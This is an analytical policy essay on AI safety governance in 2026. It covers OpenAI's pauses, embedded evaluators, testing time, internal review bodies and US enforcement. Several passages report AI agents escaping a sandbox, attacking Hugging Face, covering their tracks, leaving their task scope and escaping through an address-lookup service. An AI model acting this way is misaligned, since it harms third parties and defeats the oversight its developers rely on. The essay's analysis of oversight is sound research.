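OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice in 2026. In July, thousands of its AI agents broke out of a sandbox, a test environment without internet access, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks and announced better security on 18 August. On 20 September, another agent escaped by using a service that looks up internet addresses to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*,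 reports that the company paused training again until it could confirm the repair and attack its own system to look for other gaps.

OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can delay releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has said that the committee formally requested a delay twice, that its questions held up other models "many other times as well", and that there was no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, welcomes this but points out that the public still doesn't know when or why the committee used its power.

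These cases suggest that competition doesn't always force a company to release as soon as it can. They also fit Armstrong and colleagues' model fairly well, at least for Mythos, because a leader with a comfortable gap can take more care. But the evidence is limited. OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked or escaped, so its pauses show a company reacting to harm, and the second escape came only 33 days after OpenAI announced its improvements. The restricted releases were a response to the risk of hacking, which threatens the developers' own customers, so caution also made commercial sense, and a company can charge the selected customers while access is restricted.

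### Evaluators who work inside the company

The agent attacks exposed a gap in outside testing, which usually examines finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model can do damage inside the company long before launch. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and habits, which a tester can't examine by querying a model.

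AI companies often apply looser safeguards to models in internal testing than to the public versions. OpenAI's safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's models ran without the monitoring used for their public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of GovAI as saying that models at this stage "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing".

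An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to unreleased models and internal records. METR tried a version of this from 16 February to 16 March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions other than what it notes.

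Competition then seems to have raised the standard. After Anthropic pledged in September to admit outside evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them employee-level access too. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements, using terms from Anthropic's October announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

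| Evaluator and developer | Staff and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced in October | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Training, evaluations and internal use, within an agreed scope | Apollo may explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work |
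| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw reasoning and selected internal evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may publish no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's version falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers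 worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners but agrees that it hasn't kept Altman's pledge.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seems to me the most serious restriction in the table, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI before release. Transluce will at least give its full findings to the board's safety committee. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will report which access requests the company refused.

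Redactions can matter even when the developer has no veto. In November METR published an assessment of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its conclusions, and it criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Reviews can also arrive late. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report, which covers Claude Opus 4.6, came out in May.

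### Is shorter testing worse testing?

A short testing period need not be less thorough than a long one, because computers can now do much of the work. Suppose a fault appears in one run out of 10,000. A developer that runs 1,000 tests has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and one that runs 30,000 has about a 95 percent chance. If machines can run all 30,000 at the same time, a weekend of automated testing is more likely to find the fault than a month of testing by hand. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, partly because a model or the software around it may change within days of an audit.

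Automation speeds up safety testing less when each step depends on the one before. If a test requires a model to work for a full day, and the testers need ten attempts to get the bugs out of their tools, the process takes ten days however many computers they have. Some faults also take time to appear. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the examples of models that work in swarms, carry out long tasks or keep memories. It proposes a legal minimum of 10 days, possibly rising to 90, between registering a model version with an auditor and using it inside the company.

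Someone also has to review the test results. After the recent incidents, investigators used AI tools to review the agents' records, and Chan called those tools "super, super unreliable". His colleague Sam Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to cover their tracks. If so, a developer could run many tests and still overlook the worst result. Running more tests of the same kind also won't help much if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

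A short testing period can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Charnock and colleagues expect longer access to reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers, since testers can repeat a surprising result before they report it.

Spending fewer days on familiar, repeatable tests may do no harm, but giving experts less time to explore an unfamiliar model probably makes testing worse. The outside testers in the April 2025 reports seem to have lost this second kind of time. Nobody has published the figures needed to confirm that their testing suffered, such as how many serious faults they missed in a week that they would have found in a month.

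### What a proper record would include

System cards are a poor basis for such figures. Campsie and colleagues found that developers often test different things, and that even when two report the same test, they may have used different versions or settings. A useful record would cover every major release from each developer and include five entries:

- Days: the time between testers getting working access and the release, with separate figures for employees and outsiders.
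- Staff hours: five people working for 20 days put in 100 days of work, while 40 people working for five days put in 200, so calendar time alone can mislead.
- Tests run: a core set that stays the same from model to model, any new tests, and the tests the developer dropped, with its reasons.
- Version tested: which checkpoint each result came from, and what the developer changed afterwards.
- Faults found after release: when they came to light, how serious they were, and whether an existing test should have caught them.

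The version entry would be fairly easy to verify. Under annawang's proposal, a developer would file a hash with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights (the numbers that training produces). If the released model's hash differed from the tested model's, the auditor would know that the developer had changed the model. Google and its critics could have used this check to settle their argument over Deep Think in minutes.

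Faults are harder to compare, because a popular model will accumulate more reports than an obscure one, and a company that looks hard for problems will find more of them. One solution is for outsiders to test each model with the same effort after its launch. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* already does something like this. The company runs its own tests on each new release, keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and publishes every result. In its test of safeguards against chemical weapons misuse, attacks succeeded 5.7 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates don't measure how thoroughly the developers tested their models, but a developer whose scores got worse as its testing hours fell would need to explain why.

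If the record also included the date of the nearest rival release, it could be used to check whether competitive pressure reduces testing, that is, whether a company tested less before weeks crowded with releases, like the one in September 2026, and more again in quieter months. Most of these numbers would have to come from the developers, who have an interest in how they look. Checking staff hours against internal records would be a good job for the embedded evaluators, if their contracts let them publish what they find.

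## Who reviews the ethics of AI work inside companies

A safety test protects people only if someone who can delay the release acts on the result. Before experimenting on people, university researchers usually need approval from a board that can refuse it. AI companies have designed their own review bodies, many of which can only advise the executives who want to release the product.

### What an institutional review board does

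An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that examines research on people before it begins. In 1974, Congress passed the law that led to the American system, after the press revealed that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis to study the disease. A federal regulation called the Common Rule now governs the boards.

Each board has at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. Members check that the researchers have kept risks to participants low, that the expected benefits justify the remaining risks, and that participants will give informed consent, which the board can waive in some cases. They can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and they can suspend one that goes wrong. University officials may block a study the board has approved but may not approve one it has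 rejected.

The Common Rule generally applies to work that a federal agency conducts or funds, that is designed to produce generalisable knowledge, and that involves living people or their identifiable private information. Many universities review their other research in the same way. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever funds the trials, and Maryland extends the federal standard to all research on people in the state. But the Common Rule usually doesn't cover a company that tests which of two chatbots keeps users talking longer, because the company uses its own money and may only want to improve a product.

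Extending the Common Rule to AI companies would have a limited effect on safety, because the rule directs review boards not to count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as a risk of the research. A board reviewing a human uplift trial would check whether the volunteers in the laboratory were safe, but it would not be responsible for asking whether the finished model could help a terrorist. Much of the work of training a model also involves no participants for a board to protect.

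### Facebook without a review and Zurich with one

In January 2012 Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed for a week. It left out some of their friends' positive posts for one group and some of the negative posts for another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) that people who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand. The effect was tiny, but Facebook had tried to change people's moods without asking them.

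Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its board didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. The journal later noted in an expression of concern that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule. So no independent board examined the experiment before it went ahead. In October 2014 Facebook announced a panel of its own employees to review sensitive research.

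Researchers at the University of Zurich did submit their experiment for review. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posed as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, among others. For some comments, the researchers used a second model to guess the age, sex, ethnicity and politics of the person they were replying to from that person's earlier posts. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments.

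A faculty ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024. The university later said the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their method better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. But the advice wasn't binding. The forum's moderators, who exposed the experiment in April 2025, said the researchers had started tailoring arguments to individual users without going back to the committee. The university warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

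An American board could have ended the covert experiment by requiring the researchers to follow the forum's rules. But a committee with a veto might still have approved the study, because the university, according to the moderators, continued to describe the risks as minimal after the complaints. A review needs both the power to stop a project and reviewers who recognise when to use it.

The two cases are also a reason to consider the pressure and permission links separately, because weak review can let a bad project through without competitive pressure. Facebook was not racing a rival to a finding about moods, and the Zurich researchers had no product to launch, yet both projects went ahead.

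### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

In December 2023 OpenAI created a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company to advise on catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the group works. If a new model might be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself, the decision goes through these steps:

1. Staff report on the model's capabilities.
2. Staff also report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.
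3. The group reads both reports and considers what rivals have released. It then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision.
5. The board's safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. Either can decide without consulting the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI's leadership can approve a project the group has refused, whereas university officials can overrule an IRB only to refuse a project it has approved. The decision-making rules don't require leadership to wait for the board before acting. By the definition of ethics review used here, the group has authority to question a project but not to stop it.

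The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove this override. One argument for keeping it is that a chief executive who has to answer for a decision should perhaps make it, and the board can still step in. The override would also do little harm if leadership never used it, but OpenAI hasn't published whether or how often its leaders have overruled the group.

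The group's remit is also narrow. Under the framework, harm is severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other policies. If a product team at OpenAI wanted to repeat the Zurich experiment, the group would have no obvious reason under the framework to see the plan.

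The law has since widened the range of risks OpenAI says it will assess. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework covers harmful manipulation, and classes as severe any single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. However, it calls OpenAI's approach to manipulation exploratory and favours monitoring after release over testing beforehand. It also leaves the question of who decides on releases to the older framework, so the law has changed the list of risks more than the chief executive's power.

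On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the framework's highest danger level for hacking, which is the kind of case the Safety Advisory Group exists to advise on. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned training run on hold and paused many Astra jobs, but let others continue under stricter security. That may satisfy the rule, since OpenAI was specifying safeguards as it went. The statement doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders can't tell whether the group's advice made any difference.

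An advisory group that relies on staff reports will also probably miss a danger that the staff have missed. The attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI models a few weeks earlier exposed this limit. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company now requires monitoring for its most capable models when they train with tools, and estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

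### Board committees and ethics teams

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than the advisory group. Chief executive Sam Altman led the committee when the company set it up in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Its current chair, Kolter, does not work for the company. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concludes from the corporate filings that the nonprofit can halt a model's release.

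Much of this arrangement comes from conditions that two state attorneys general set before they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. The California Attorney General (2025) required the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. If directors comply, this removes one form of competitive pressure from their decisions, but they could still argue that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

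At the time of the restructuring, the nonprofit and the company had the same directors apart from Kolter, which made it awkward for one board to oversee the other. Under a further condition, within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he asked the world to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

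Ethics teams usually have less power than either body. One example is Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Schiffer and Newton (2023) reported in the newsletter Platformer that the team warned that an image generator could hurt artists' livelihoods and suggested ways to limit the damage. They reported that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without adopting these suggestions, though the company said it had changed the tool in response to the team's concerns.

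| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | Can management overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University IRB in the US | The university | Plans for research on people | Officials can block an approved study but not approve a rejected one |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | Reports on models that might cause severe harm | Yes, and management can also decide without it |
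| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI's processes and any reports it requests | No, and the board can reverse management's decision |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, until 2023 | Management | Products in development | Yes |

Although universities appoint their own institutional review boards (IRBs), the boards are independent because the university can't overrule their votes and at least one member comes from outside it.

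It's harder to say who can stop a release at other developers. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The best governance grade, Anthropic's, was only a B.

### How ethics staff fare against deadlines

Interviews with ethics staff suggest that the table understates their difficulties. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people about ethics work at technology companies. The staff struggled to get attention in workplaces organised around product launches, and found it hard to express ethical gains in the numbers that managers reward. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they depended on, and people who raised problems often risked their careers.

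Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). They found that much responsible AI work was reactive, and that companies often acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press. Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 companies for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). They found that fairness work often depended on individuals who took it up on their own initiative.

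These samples are small, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. All three studies also predate the releases of 2026, and none followed the same teams over several years. They are good evidence that launch schedules crowd out ethics work, but they can't show that the problem has grown or is worse at companies with closer rivals.

### Closed teams and departing staff

There is some direct evidence of competitive pressure in the Microsoft case. The company's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022, and Schiffer and Newton quote an executive telling the team that top management wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". Microsoft closed the team in March 2023 but kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and said its overall investment in such work was growing.

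In May 2024, OpenAI broke up its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* reports that the company reassigned the members to other work. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded another team at the end of July 2026: Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that separate leaders are responsible for areas such as biological risk and hacking. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody seems to have lost a job. Dividing the work might bring safety staff closer to the people building the models, but it could also leave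 nobody with a complete view of a model's risks. Finding out which happened would require comparing the reports that reached the Safety Advisory Group before and after July.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk.

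David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued in an Atlantic essay on 3 October that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, and that AI companies needed the rigour of nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the company had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, days earlier because the model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks.

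Robinson is better placed than Coxon to judge safety practice, because he worked on the launches he criticises, whereas Coxon did pretraining research. But Robinson mainly criticises a method OpenAI has long used. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that releasing models and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", which he says grow as models become more capable. If he is right, safety practice could erode relative to the risks even if OpenAI were as careful as before.

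Departures of safety staff are weak evidence of a trend because their number depends on how many people a company employs. If 2 percent of safety staff resign in protest each year, a company with 50 of them loses one and a company with 500 loses ten. Newspapers would report ten times as many resignations, even though the staff were no unhappier. Journalists also seldom report on people who stay because they think things are improving, or who leave quietly to protect their careers or shares. An anonymous survey of all safety staff, with the same questions every year, would be far more informative.

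Dismissals can make such testimony rarer. OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the time Robinson left, reportedly for mishandling sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's norms as they understood them. They also said that colleagues had become afraid to speak. This is only their account, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. But OpenAI's framework relies on employees to report breaches, so uncertainty about what they are allowed to say weakens the review even if the firings were justified.

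### Do review boards only slow work down?

Carl Schneider, a law professor, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that IRBs delay useful research and do more harm than good. There is solid evidence that their reviews can take a lot of staff time and produce inconsistent decisions. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) reports that getting one low-risk study through the boards of 43 veterans' medical centres took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. One board exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky.

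There is much less evidence of the benefits. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covers 43 studies of American boards, none of which measured whether the boards protected participants. The boards may still do so, perhaps mainly by deterring researchers from proposing abusive studies, which are hard to count if nobody proposes them. But the evidence is too weak to promise that a similar board would make AI safer.

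The objection that review causes delay is persuasive against sending every AI experiment to a committee, because a developer that changes its products every week would either stop doing so or treat the review as a formality. It is weaker against letting a few people veto the few releases each year that could cause severe harm, since the delay would affect little of the company's work. But competition would also be strongest over those releases, so a careful company might fall behind unless its competitors had similar boards.

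The Zurich case shows that the people in charge can ignore an advisory review after reviewers have spent time on it. OpenAI limits delays by asking its advisory group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", but this also discourages the group from recommending that the company stop. OpenAI could answer much of this criticism by publishing, for each major release, what the group recommended, what leadership decided and how many days the review added. So far, the public has little more than Kolter's brief remarks about the delays that the board's committee requested.

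## The United States: many enforcers and few binding rules

Executives at American AI companies can usually overrule the staff who review their models, so safety depends heavily on what the authorities can do to a company that trains or releases a model carelessly. No single agency is responsible for policing this, and the table lists who could act against a frontier developer in early December 2026.

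| Enforcer | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on models and serious incidents | $1 million per violation | No public case |
| California's attorney general, under older laws | Avoid unfair or fraudulent business practices and public nuisances | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, plus surrender of profits and court orders | Sued OpenAI in November 2026 |
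| New York's attorney general, under the RAISE Act | Close to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None, since the act starts in January 2027 |
| Other state attorneys general | Mostly consumer protection | Varies by state | At least eight states have sued OpenAI |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Avoid unfair or deceptive practices | Usually no fine for a first breach, then about $53,000 per violation of an order | Subpoenas and demands for testimony |
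| Commerce Department | Obey export controls, but no general duty to make models safe | $1 million and 20 years in prison for a wilful export violation | Ordered the suspension of access to Claude Fable 5 |
| Private plaintiffs | Ordinary duties of care, competition law and others | Damages, usually without a fixed cap | Several suits, including one over the calls for a slowdown |

### What SB 53 covers

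SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Large developers must publish a safety framework and reports on their models, and send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties also apply to false and misleading statements, and only the attorney general can seek them (McGuireWoods, 2025). Whistleblowers can sue a company that violates their rights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. However, the law creates no new liability for harm that AI causes, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

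SB 53 also allows fines against a developer that breaks its own framework, which gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. But the developer may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Many of the weakened commitments that Zhu counted would probably be lawful under this rule. A cautious company lawyer might recommend promising less, because each specific commitment adds to the risk of a fine.

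No SB 53 enforcement action seems to have become public by early December 2026. The state said the July attack on Hugging Face, which had looked like an obvious first case, did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, though the intrusion was serious. The company found that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

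This gap comes from the wording of the rule, not from decentralised enforcement. A single national agency applying the same definition would have received no report either. California could fix the wording without changing who enforces the rule.

In August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This wording fits the Hugging Face attack so closely that it might not cover a different kind of incident. Still, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts, so the change would bind OpenAI's rivals too. OpenAI may also be trying to repair its reputation.

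New York's RAISE Act will add a shorter, 72-hour reporting deadline and an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Most of its other duties resemble California's, so its main practical effect may be to let a second attorney general sue over the same omission.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. The suit does not rely mainly on SB 53. The state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

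Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment they could break out of, and missed signs that they had already broken out. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for.

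OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California got the larger number by investigating, which is some support for having an enforcer with subpoena power. But California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

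OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He also said that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

In its complaint, the state blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This bears directly on whether competitive pressure erodes safety practice, but it is still only an allegation, and a company with no close rival can also be tempted to put growth first. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal messages about why OpenAI tested the models as it did. Those messages would be better evidence about competitive pressure than anything the company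 has published.

### State suits over children and the federal inquiry

By October, at least eight other states had sued OpenAI over harm to children and adults. The states say that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, and that its agreeable manner draws in teenagers and other vulnerable users. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

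The suits show that states can act against a large AI company without waiting for a special AI law. They differ from the Hugging Face attack because the alleged victims are OpenAI's own users, and a parent can show a court a conversation with a chatbot. If the suits succeed, developers will have stronger reasons to protect young users, but perhaps no more reason to test for dangers to outsiders.

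The FTC's inquiry could reach further. In mid-October the agency confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects that it may face significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

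The FTC has broad powers to investigate but weaker powers to punish. It can rarely fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and usually has to obtain an order and then show that the company violated it. In 2021, the Supreme Court's ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* removed one of the agency's main ways of recovering money for consumers in court. The most likely outcome for a developer is therefore an order with years of supervision, which could matter more than a fine if it required proper testing.

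### The order on Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department acted faster than any of these enforcers. In June 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the department ordered access to the model suspended. Hiscott and colleagues describe the limits on Fable 5 and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as requested by the government. The difference matters because an order requires legal authority, while a company can, at least in theory, refuse a request.

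Either way, the episode suggests that American developers can't release whatever they like. It also gives some support to the remedy link, since one federal department restricted a model within weeks, faster than a lawsuit after the event could, while the states were still investigating incidents months later.

But suspensions improve safety testing only if they depend on how well a model was tested. If the government suspends models that weren't tested properly, other developers will test more to avoid the same treatment. If it suspends models because they are very capable, more testing won't help a developer avoid suspension. Congress has set no test that a model must pass before release, so developers can't easily tell which of these policies they face. The next administration could also change the policy.

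Anthropic was offering a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, to the public by November, so the June restriction interrupted its business but did not become a lasting ban on models of this class.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has since turned to promises from AI companies. On 29 September the president and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general). Under the Accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

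The Accord is voluntary, although its deadlines make it look like regulation. Congress has not passed a law that requires companies to keep these commitments or penalizes them for breaking them, and a president can't create such a penalty by signing an agreement. Duball calls the framework nonbinding in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said at the time that the companies would still have to make their commitments more specific.

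The Accord could gain some legal force indirectly. If a company told the public that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC or a state attorney general could treat the statement as deceptive. California is already using this approach against OpenAI's earlier assurances about monitoring. This works only against statements that are clear enough to be false, so the companies have a reason to keep their commitments vague.

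Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated a preliminary version of the commitments before the companies met the president, according to people Duball cites. His role doesn't make the commitments bad, and he called them "a start", but it shows that companies can shape a national framework as well as a state one. People who expect central enforcement to escape industry influence need to explain why that influence would be weaker at the federal level than in California.

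### Three bills and the dispute over state law

Binding federal rules would need an act of Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What distinguishes it |
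|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

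The MONITOR Act would change the regime most clearly, by replacing the current freedom to release models with a form of licensing. The SAFE AI Act would cover an earlier stage of development, when the Hugging Face attack began, and its liability rule would let victims recover losses without relying on an attorney general. However, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time in this industry. The FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but would do less to define adequate care for developers in advance.

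None of the bills would override stronger state laws. The main dispute is over preemption, in which federal law replaces state law or prevents states from enforcing it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal those laws, so the administration needs a judge or Congress to agree with it.

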